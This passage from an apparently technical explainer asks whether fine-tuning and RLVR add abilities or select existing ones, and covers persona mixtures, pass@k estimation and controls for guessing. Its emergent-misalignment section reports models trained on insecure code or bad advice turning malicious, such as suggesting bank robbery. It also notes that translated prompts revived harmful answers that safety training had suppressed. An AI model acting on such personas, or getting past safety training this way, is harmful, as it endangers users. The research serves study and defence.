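where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the example answers. Take the random 20-digit account number from the previous section, which the base model could guess with probability $10^{-20}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward of about 4.6 for that number and 0 for the rest would raise its probability to about one half, and a larger reward would make it nearly certain. The formula describes the change perfectly well, yet the number obviously came from the training data. Li and Liu say the reweighting account breaks down as the base probability approaches zero, since the required reward then grows without limit. But the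 mathematics gives no warning at any particular point before that, so one has to ask where the answers came from.

Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, a form of RLVR, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same set of maths problems. With 256 attempts per question, the SFT model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four of them. This fits the idea that examples can bring in solutions that a model's own sampling would miss, but it doesn't prove it, because SFT may just preserve more variety among solutions the base model already had.

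### The limits of learning from samples

The ideal optimum takes every possible answer into account, but an RLVR program learns only from the answers it samples. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 0.16% chance of containing a success, so training would have to try the problem about 625 times, on average, to find one. Until then the correctness reward gives no signal, which is also true of the simpler method without groups that *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses.

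Collecting many base-model answers beforehand doesn't remove the problem. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that even a perfect optimiser can't recover the part of the ideal distribution that lies outside the stored answers. Rare successes also make poor training data when they appear. By the paper's measure of effective sample size, 10,000 base-model answers in the one-in-10,000 example are worth only about two answers drawn from the ideal distribution.

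A model that sometimes earns a reward may still not learn to reason correctly. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must choose the right subtask at each step. If the base model is poor, one right choice may barely improve its chance of a correct final answer, because it is likely to choose wrongly at other steps. Flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer still earns rewards, so training can reinforce it and converge on it.

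*SAGE* (2026) presents the sampling limit as a theorem. Under its assumptions about the number of samples, ordinary RLVR with a KL penalty can't make a correct answer reasonably likely unless the base model already gave it more than negligible probability. The paper proposes guiding the sampling towards valid solutions to which the base model gives too little probability. The limit depends on what training can detect, so it doesn't apply to the ideal formula, as the rise from 0.01% to 69% shows.

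Some training methods also use wrong answers. Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, regardless of the other answers sampled for the same problem, so a problem with no correct answers still produced an update. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. On both benchmarks they tested, the resulting model solved more problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts per problem. Lowering the probability of wrong answers has to raise the probability of something else. If a few common mistakes take up 99% of the probability, removing them and rescaling makes every other answer 100 times as likely, including correct answers that never appeared in a sample. A real update won't spread the probability so evenly, but penalising wrong answers can still lead the model to a correct solution that was never sampled in training.

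## Fine-tuning as a choice among processes the base model can already imitate

Fine-tuning can reweight whole groups of answers at once, such as those a particular kind of writer would give. Pre-training text includes writing by professional mathematicians, hurried students and people making jokes, and a model predicts a document better if it can infer from the opening lines which kind of writer produced it. If the base model can imitate all these writers, fine-tuning might raise its score on mathematics problems just by making it imitate the mathematicians more often.

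### The mixture formula and its origins

A latent process is an unobserved source of text, such as a kind of author, a character or a solution method. If $z$ stands for the process, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The weight $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that process $z$ is writing, given the prompt. The other factor is the probability that this process would write $y$. Fine-tuning can change the result in three ways:

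- Selection changes the weights, so the model imitates some processes more often and others less.
- Improvement changes what an existing process writes, for example by making a careful solver more accurate.
- Addition gives the model a process that it could not imitate before.

Pure selection is elicitation, and addition is new competence. Improvement could be either, depending on how far the process moves.

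Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this formula to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 rates "Polish" the most probable continuation. On their account, the model infers what the examples have in common, which they call a concept. Bayes' rule gives the weight of any concept $z$ relative to the right one, $z^*$, after $n$ examples:

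$$\frac{p(z\mid \text{examples})}{p(z^*\mid \text{examples})}=\frac{p(z)}{p(z^*)}\,e^{n r}$$

Here $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. When the examples fit $z^*$ better than a wrong concept, $r$ is negative and the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions then approach the best possible accuracy, provided that pre-training included the right concept and that each example carries enough information to outweigh the mismatch between pre-training text and a prompt made of unrelated examples.

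They tested this on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Small networks trained on this text were more accurate when the prompts contained more and longer examples. Extra examples didn't help when the training text came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from five new concepts. Prompting could therefore select a process that the network had learned but could not supply a missing one. The experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning could supply a missing process.

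Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the idea to authors. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time, so it could imitate an author with consistent beliefs even though it had none itself.

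Authors can differ in skill as well as belief. The essay *Simulators*, published in 2022 under the name janus, argues that a model trained to predict text can simulate characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. A wrong answer may therefore be an accurate imitation of someone who would get the question wrong. The essay quotes a user who told a model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and immediately got the correct answer. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a change of character could look like a change of ability.

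Researchers disagree about how closely real models follow Bayes' rule. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, closely mimicked an ideal Bayesian predictor. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites contrary evidence that language models violate a requirement of Bayesian prediction. When the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example.

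The mixture formula holds either way, because it is an identity of probability theory that any output distribution satisfies for some choice of processes. If someone defined one process per answer, every change would count as selection. The formula yields a testable claim only if an evaluator specifies the processes in advance and can observe each of them in the base model.

### Two solvers

Suppose the base model in the running example imitates two kinds of solver. The careless one gets 10% of problems right and the careful one 80%. The base model gives the careless solver a weight of 98%, and fine-tuning cuts this to 10%:

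| | Careless solver | Careful solver | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98% × 10% | 2% × 80% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 10% × 10% | 90% × 80% | 73% |

Fine-tuning took the model from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time by changing which solver it imitates, without improving either solver.

By Bayes' rule, a change this large needs very little evidence. A correct answer is eight times as likely from the careful solver, so three correct answers multiply the odds in its favour by 512 and raise its weight from 2% to 91%. Gradient training is much less efficient than an ideal Bayesian, but the calculation suggests why a small set of examples could greatly change a model's behaviour. One could test this by putting three correct worked problems in the base model's prompt, which should have much the same effect.

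However, no weighting of these two solvers can raise the success rate on a problem above 80%. If the fine-tuned model solved the problem 90% of the time, training must have improved a solver or added one. The maximum is higher across a varied set of problems, because the model can learn to use the better solver for each one, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models did with forward and backward reasoning.

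### Why counting right answers can't identify the cause

A second model has only one solver, which training improved from 11.4% to 73%. To compare this model with the fine-tuned mixture, an evaluator gives both the same problem $n$ times and marks each answer right or wrong.

On each attempt, the mixture draws a solver at random and then an answer from that solver. Its chance of being right is

$$s=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$$

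The single solver's chance is also 0.73. Since attempts are independent, any particular record with $k$ right answers has probability

$$s^k(1-s)^{n-k}$$

under both models. Every possible record is therefore exactly as likely under one as under the other, whether the evaluator draws ten samples or ten million. More samples give a better estimate of $s$, but no information about how it arose. The same proof covers the two base models at 11.4%. It also covers pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, which depends only on $s$.

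Adding more problems doesn't help by itself, because a single solver could have any pattern of success rates across them. The evaluator needs to know each solver's success rates separately.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example of the same ambiguity in a model's apparent honesty. Suppose a base model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both could give the same answer about the Olympics, but a question about an unrelated event in 2022 might distinguish them, because Bob wouldn't know about that either.

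### Evidence that can separate them

Follow-up questions work because a process tends to persist through a document, as in Andreas's encyclopedia. An evaluator can use this by putting five equally difficult problems in one prompt. If the base model picks one solver and keeps it, it gets all five right about 0.66% of the time, almost always when it has picked the careful solver. A single solver with an independent 11.4% chance on each problem would get all five right about 0.002% of the time. A rate far above 0.002% therefore favours the mixture but doesn't prove it, since a single solver might also do better after a correct answer, perhaps because it can copy the method.

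Suppose the careful solver writes out each step and checks the result, while the careless one jumps to an answer. The evaluator can then also sort answers by style and compare success rates within each group before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only selects between the processes, the careful group grows from 2% of answers to 90%, but its success rate stays at 80%. If fine-tuning improves the processes, success rates rise within the groups. Measuring a rare process takes many samples. 1,000 base-model answers would include only about 20 careful ones, and 16 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

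Sorting answers by style can also distinguish a change of solver from the ideal reweighting under a KL penalty. That reweighting keeps the base model's mix of correct answers, so about 86% of them would still come from the careless solver, even at 73% overall accuracy. Style alone can mislead, though, because fine-tuning can teach a model to lay out steps without making the steps better.

A prompt can also select a process directly. If the base model succeeds about 80% of the time when given the opening of a careful solution, it could already imitate a careful solver. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) used prompts to test whether abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have destroyed could be recovered. Their method, conjugate prompting, rewrites a prompt so that it requires the same ability but looks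 less like the fine-tuning data. Because that data was mostly English, they translated prompts into other languages. This restored some of the in-context learning that instruction tuning had weakened, and also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

If training had erased these abilities, translation could not have restored them. The loss therefore came at least partly from a change in which abilities the model used, and this change was strongest on prompts that resembled the training data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability, but only indirect evidence that gains also come from such a change.

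### Emergent misalignment and persona features

The best-studied case of apparent selection involves character rather than skill. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and got similar results by training on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same subjects didn't have this effect.

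The mixture view can explain this. People who deliberately give harmful advice on one subject are more likely to do so on others. Raising the weight of such a persona (a kind of character the model can imitate) therefore makes the training answers more probable and also changes the model's behaviour on other subjects.

Wang and colleagues looked for these personas inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activity from pre-training text, then:

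1. measured how much each of its 2.1 million features rose after fine-tuning, on 44 test questions;
2. took the 1,000 features that looked most promising and added each one artificially to the original model's activity;
3. kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in its activation perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the set studied. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the measured rate of misalignment was still zero. An internal measurement can therefore detect a shift before it appears in sampled answers.

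Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less detail about a malicious character than thousands of written examples do. They take this to suggest that the character was already represented in the model. Some chains of thought mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

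The shift was easy to undo. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and a similarly small amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The health advice almost eliminated the broad misalignment but left part of the narrow habit, since the model retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

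A sparse autoencoder trained on pre-training text describes changes in terms of features found in that text, so the method is biased towards finding old features and could easily miss a direction that fine-tuning created. Different training sets also produced different patterns of bad behaviour, and none of these matched the effect of any single feature, so the change is more complicated than one villainous character taking over.

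Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) address some of these doubts in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which repeats the comparison on four models with public weights. Adding a single feature to aligned models raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and steering could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers traced the features to stories about villains and domination among a million web documents from a public pre-training collection.

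*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model has been trained, then compares their effects with those of equally large sets of random directions. This is stronger evidence that the persona existed before the misalignment than finding its traces in a model that is already misaligned.

Selection may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep personas apart, which would change the processes themselves as well as how much weight each one gets. It proposes repeating the harmful training with an added objective that preserves the answers the base model gives to a questionnaire when playing different characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the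 other characters stayed distinct, selection could happen without that damage.

### What persona selection predicts

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend this explanation to the assistants people use every day. In their *persona selection model*, pre-training gives a language model a distribution over personas, including many versions of the character labelled "Assistant" in a dialogue. Each later training example counts as evidence about that character. Training raises the weight of versions that would have given the example answer and lowers the weight of the rest.

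The post appeared after most of the findings it discusses, so few of them test a prediction it made in advance. Some still follow directly from its central claim. If training examples act as evidence about character, changing the request should change what the model learns, even when the answers stay the same. Training on insecure code, for example, causes broad misalignment, but training on the same code does not when the user's prompt explicitly asks for it. Writing insecure code on request is little evidence of malice, so the claim accounts for this difference, while an explanation based only on the content of the answers would not.

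The view also predicts that training a model to show one trait should bring out others that occur with it in people. After Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names, it sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. The view also implies that the characters fine-tuning selects already exist in the base model. Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that a direction inside chat models tracks how much they behave like an assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding pre-trained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

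Other findings fit the persona view only with extra assumptions. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The text ended during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued with the outcome leading to the harmless question 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its pre-trained counterpart typically gave each outcome about an even chance. If fine-tuning had only changed the Assistant's character, it shouldn't have affected the user's coin flip. The persona view can explain the result if the Assistant's traits also affect text outside the Assistant's turns, but it gave no particular reason to expect this.

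Fine-tuned models also contain some features that their base models lack, under 1% of the total in one study that the post cites. For reasons like this, Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning purely as Bayesian conditioning of the base model.

Most of this evidence concerns character, and a model needs no new skill to give villainous advice. Skill is relevant when a model can write good code but often writes mediocre code, because mediocre code is a more likely continuation of the text it has seen. Marks and colleagues think later training often gets such a model to write the better code. They describe the evidence on whether that training also teaches new abilities as unsettled. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

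The account given by Marks and colleagues allows fine-tuning to add new abilities as well as change which existing ones the model uses. For example, no persona in the pre-training data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later. They describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the format. That description would fit any ability training might add, so evidence that a fine-tuned model still acts as a persona does not show that the persona's skills came from the base model.

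## Comparing many samples from both models

The most widely used behavioural test is to give both models many attempts at the same problems. The evaluator needs only a way to check the answers, but lucky guesses, small samples and unequal settings can be mistaken for differences in ability.

### The procedure

1. Choose problems whose answers a program can check, ideally ones published after the base model finished training, so that it can't have memorised the solutions.
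2. Set the same prompt, temperature and maximum answer length for both models.
3. Sample $n$ answers to each problem from each model, and count the number $c$ that are correct.
4. For each value of $k$ up to $n$, estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.
5. Average the estimates over all problems, and plot them against $k$ for each model.

The usual estimate for one problem comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

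$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$ samples, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. Their ratio is the chance that a random group of $k$ answers contains no correct one.

Suppose a model gives 2 correct answers in 256 attempts, and the evaluator wants pass@64. One correct answer has a 192/256 chance of falling outside a random group of 64, and the other then has a 191/255 chance. The estimate is

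$$1-\frac{192}{256}\times\frac{191}{255}\approx 0.44$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that the formula above is unbiased, while putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-s)^k$ gives too low a value on average. Here, the observed rate of 2/256 would give 39%. *CodeGen* (2022) warns that computing the unbiased formula directly is numerically unstable. The number of ways to choose 64 answers from 256 has more than 60 digits, so it is safer to multiply a short series of fractions, as in the example.

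### Reliability and reach

At $k=1$, the measure is the average success rate for a single request. At large $k$, it is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all. A problem with a 0.5% success rate barely affects pass@1, but at $k=1{,}024$ it counts as 99.4% solved.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, A reaches 99.9% and B stays at 50%.

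This is why evaluators compare whole curves. If fine-tuning only made existing solutions more frequent, the fine-tuned model should lead at small $k$ and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows. If fine-tuning added solutions that the base model can't find within the sampling budget, some of that lead should remain.

### Lucky guesses

As the AIME example showed, random guesses will eventually hit the right answer. The table gives the chance that a program picking answers uniformly at random is right at least once:

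| Possible answers | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 30 | 42% | 98.7% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |

The last row applies to AIME. The middle row resembles a set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, which had only 30 different answers. Their starting model reached a pass@k of 100% on these problems with 8,192 attempts, but that is almost no evidence that it understood probability.

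Language models rarely guess uniformly, and more often write a flawed argument that happens to end in the right number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from Qwen2.5-32B. On an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, and still arrived at the correct answer of 480. In another case, it set up a calculation about a tetrahedron, skipped it, and stated the correct answer, 104, which could have come from luck or from memory of a published solution.

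One way to control for guessing is to choose tasks whose answers are hard to guess. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason. Yue and colleagues consider code a safer test than mathematics because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

Another way to account for guessing is to remove the problems that a model can guess. Yue and colleagues asked a base model to answer the 30 AIME problems from 2024 with no written reasoning. If it was sometimes right, but in less than about 5% of attempts, they treated the problem as guessable and dropped it. They kept problems that it often answered correctly, because those were probably easy. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much as before. However, which problems the filter removes depends on how many answers are sampled. With 1,024 uniform guesses per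 problem, about 64% of the problems would look guessable.

It may be better to use the direct answers to estimate how often guessing works. If guesses are right once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting at least 10 correct answers in 1,024 by guessing is less than one in a million. A single correct answer would not be surprising. This control isn't perfect, because a flawed argument can narrow the range of plausible answers and so succeed more often than a blind guess.

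Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, take the simplest precaution and stop at $k=32$. They argue that with a very large $k$, models have more chances to reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning and become harder to tell apart. At $k=32$, a random guesser would solve only about 3% of AIME problems. But 32 samples will also often miss rare abilities. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has only a 28% chance of solving it in 32.

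### Too few samples

If a model fails all $n$ attempts, its success rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 256 attempts, the limit is about 1.2%. A behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256.

If a model produces a behaviour about once in 10,000 attempts, detecting it with 95% probability takes about 30,000 attempts. For 30 problems with 1,000-token answers, that means generating about 900 million tokens from the base model alone. Many published comparisons use too few samples to rule out the rare successes that reinforcement learning is good at amplifying.

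The estimate is also noisy when $k$ is as large as $n$, because each problem then scores either 0 or 1. For a problem with a 0.5% success rate, the true pass@256 is 72%. The estimate from 256 samples is 100% in 72% of experiments and zero in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 45 percentage points. Estimating pass@256 from 1,024 samples cuts this to about 17 points. Yue and colleagues set $n$ equal to the largest $k$ on each curve, so the estimate for any single problem is least precise at the right-hand end, which matters most for judging what the base model can solve.

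### Problems that only look newly solved

The fine-tuned model will often solve some problems that the base model didn't. Some of these differences will be due to chance, even though they look like the best evidence for a new ability.

Suppose a test includes 100 problems, each of which the base model solves on 0.5% of attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it will fail to solve about 28 of them. If the evaluator then gives the same model another 256 attempts at each of those 28, it will solve about 20. A fine-tuned model that had learned nothing would therefore appear to have gained the ability to solve about 20 problems.

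To correct for this, the evaluator draws a second batch of samples from the base model as a control. Among the problems that the first base batch missed, the evaluator counts how many the fine-tuned model solves and how many the second base batch solves. Only the amount by which the fine-tuned model's count exceeds the second base batch's count suggests that fine-tuning made a difference. The control takes fairly little compute because it covers only the missed problems. Problems that the fine-tuned model seems to have lost the ability to solve need a similar control, using a second batch from the fine-tuned model.

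Even a clear excess doesn't establish that an ability is new. If fine-tuning raised the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 50% on each of the 28 missed problems, the fine-tuned model would solve all 28, while the second batch of samples from the base model would solve about 20. The excess of eight would be real, even though the base model could already solve all 28. The evaluator has to keep sampling the base model on the remaining eight, or claim only that it didn't solve them in 512 attempts.

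### Prompts, temperature and answer length

Yue and colleagues gave both models the prompt used in RLVR training and left out worked examples so that these wouldn't add to the base model's reasoning. The comparison may be unfair to the base model, because the fine-tuned model was trained with that prompt, while the base model might continue it as if it were the start of some other kind of document.

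*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used a search to find short openings for a base model's answer, some as short as "To determine". For one base model, such an opening raised pass@1 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 42.2% to 77.9%, but raised pass@16 only from 94.0% to 95.4%. An evaluator who compared a fine-tuned model with the base model given only the plain prompt could have credited training with a gain of more than 35 points that two or three words can produce.

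It makes sense to test the base model twice, once with the fine-tuned model's prompt and once with the best prompt available for the base model. The evaluator should choose the second prompt using problems outside the test set, since a search over many prompts will otherwise find one that happens to suit the test. The grading program should also accept a correct result anywhere in the base model's output.

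Temperature is harder to equalise because fine-tuning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. The same temperature can then produce varied answers from the base model and nearly identical ones from the fine-tuned model. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for both, and found that the base model did worse above 1.0 while the fine-tuned model changed little. They also raised the fine-tuned model's temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's, measured by entropy. On one benchmark this took a temperature of 0.9. The fine-tuned model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower variety explained only part of the difference.

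Sampling settings can also hide a rare method. Suppose a single token determines which of two methods the base model uses, and it picks the better one 1% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.6, it does so about 0.05% of the time. Yue and colleagues also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The other token exceeds that share alone, so the model would never use the better method. A low temperature still helps with long calculations, where an unlikely token is usually a mistake. The evaluator should therefore try several temperatures, again choosing between them on separate problems, and relax the top-p cutoff when searching for rare solutions. Each extra setting requires another full set of samples.

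A maximum answer length can favour either model. If fine-tuning taught a model to write long chains of thought, a low limit will cut off many of its answers. A high limit lets it use more tokens per attempt than the base model, and 256 answers of 4,000 tokens take as many tokens as 1,024 answers of 1,000. To find out what the base model could do with the same amount of computation, the comparison should be made at equal numbers of tokens as well as equal numbers of attempts.

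### Averages that hide gains and losses

Two models can have the same average while solving different problems. Yue and colleagues list which of about 50 coding problems a model solved before and after RLVR. After training, the model missed four problems it had solved before and solved one it had missed, so the total fell from 23 to 20.

The list is more informative than the totals, but it isn't conclusive. Problem 430 might be a real gain, or the earlier model might solve it in a second batch of samples. The losses are uncertain too. If each of the five changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time.

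Small tests make this worse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several models on three AIME exams, using 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. On the 2026 exam at $k=32$, the base model solved 11 problems (36.7%) and a model trained with RLVR on mathematics solved 9 (30.0%). The trained models' gains at this $k$ varied from exam to exam, so pooling the exams would hide the variation and relying on one could mislead.

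Reports should give both models' success counts for each problem, so that readers can see whether an average gain comes from small improvements in reliability on many problems or from a few problems that went from no successes to many.

### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues propose a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its chain of thought and its final answer are correct. It uses the same formula but replaces $c$ with $d$, the number of samples that meet this standard. In the earlier example, if only one of the two correct answers had sound reasoning, the estimate at $k=64$ would fall from 44% to 25%.

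The difficulty is deciding which reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved each of 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and they found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. On their filtered AIME set, it solved seven problems that rarely. They set aside one ambiguous case and found a correct chain for five of the other six. This is good evidence that many rare successes weren't just guesses, but checking by hand is practical for only a few problems.

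Wen and colleagues instead used a model with 8 billion weights as a judge. The judge checked each chain three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority or all of the checks to pass. On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version in ordinary pass@k, but stayed behind at every $k$ up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

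A judge that makes mistakes brings back part of the guessing problem. Suppose it wrongly approves 10% of flawed chains, and a model has produced 50 correct answers to a problem, all by flawed reasoning. If the three checks err independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 76% under the majority rule and 5% under the unanimous rule. If the judge makes the same mistake every time it reads a given chain, repeating the check doesn't help and the chance is over 99%. The unanimous rule also rejects more sound chains. If each check independently rejects 10% of them, the rule rejects 27%.

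The judge was also instructed to count missing steps as errors, so it may fail a base model's correct but brief solution and pass one from a model that has learned to write out every step. Part of a gain in CoT-Pass@K could therefore come from fuller explanations. To estimate how much, human reviewers could check a random sample of the judge's decisions for both models without knowing which model wrote each chain.

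Even when a model's written reasoning is sound, the model may not have reached its answer that way. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. They used RLVR to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 40 tasks. After training, the reasoning had less influence on the answer on 19 tasks, and its influence was close to zero on 18. For tasks like these, checking the chain reveals little about how the model computed its answer. The tasks were generated puzzles, so the proportion may differ for competition mathematics.

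### Requiring reliable success

Dragoi and colleagues suggest a cheaper repair, which needs no judge. Cover@$\tau$ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. If $s_i$ is the success rate on problem $i$ and there are $T$ problems,

$$\text{Cover@}\tau=\frac{\text{number of problems with } s_i\ge\tau}{T}$$

A random guesser on AIME is right on 0.1% of attempts, so it would score 64% on pass@1,024 but almost certainly zero on Cover@0.2. Requiring consistent answers also helps filter out lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that the chance of randomly guessing a five-option question right ten times out of ten is about one in ten million.

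Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@$\tau$ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

At $k=1$ the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@$\tau$ curve. At $k=1{,}024$, about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%. Pass@1,024 therefore depends almost entirely on whether success rates are slightly above zero, and guesses are hardest to tell apart from rare real successes at such low rates.

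The new measure can considerably change how the two models compare. Dragoi and colleagues used a harder test made from five types of generated maths problem. Their starting model covered 14.9% of problems at a threshold of 0.2 and only 1.1% at 0.8. After training with GRPO, it covered 22.7% and 12.0%.

These gains show greater reliability, but they are weak evidence of new abilities, because reweighting alone can make a rare solution common enough to pass a threshold of 0.2. A high threshold excludes guesses, but it also excludes the rare successes that the test is supposed to find.

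The evaluator also has to choose the threshold, and a problem with a success rate near it can fall on either side by chance, so it is better to plot the whole curve across thresholds. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure still depends only on final answers, so a model that reliably reaches the right answer by a faulty shortcut would pass. An evaluator can also check the reasoning, but mistakes in that check add errors to the result.

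### What each result supports

Except where a row lists different conditions, the conclusions in this table assume that the evaluator has stated the sampling budget, given each model a suitable prompt and temperature, and checked for guessing.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The base model solves the problem with sound reasoning, but less often than the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning made success on this problem more frequent | Whether the model now selects a better method or carries out the same one better |
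| The base model is right about as often as guessing would predict, and nobody has checked the reasoning | Its final answer is sometimes correct | That it can solve the problem |
| The base model fails all $n$ attempts and the fine-tuned model succeeds | The base model's success rate is probably below $3/n$ | That the ability is new, since a second base batch might succeed |
| Two base batches fail and the fine-tuned model succeeds repeatedly | The solution was probably outside the base model's reach for that budget | That the base model lacked the component skills, or that training supplied new information |
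| The fine-tuned model leads at small $k$ and the base model leads at large $k$ | Fine-tuning improved average reliability and reduced average reach under these settings | That the fine-tuned model gained no individual problems, or that training erased the abilities it no longer shows |
| The fine-tuned model leads at every $k$ tested | Its average reach is wider within that budget | That the base model wouldn't catch up with more samples |
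| Cover@$\tau$ rises but pass@k at large $k$ doesn't | The model succeeds reliably on more problems | That it can solve problems the base model never could |
| A better prompt for the base model closes most of the gap | Much of the measured gain came from how the evaluator asked | That fine-tuning changed nothing else |

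## What repeated sampling has shown about reinforcement learning

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared a range of models before and after RLVR. They found that the original model usually solved more problems than the trained one when both had enough attempts. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable without giving it new ways to reason. Later studies have challenged this, some by questioning what a drop in pass@k means and others by training models differently.

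### Curves that cross

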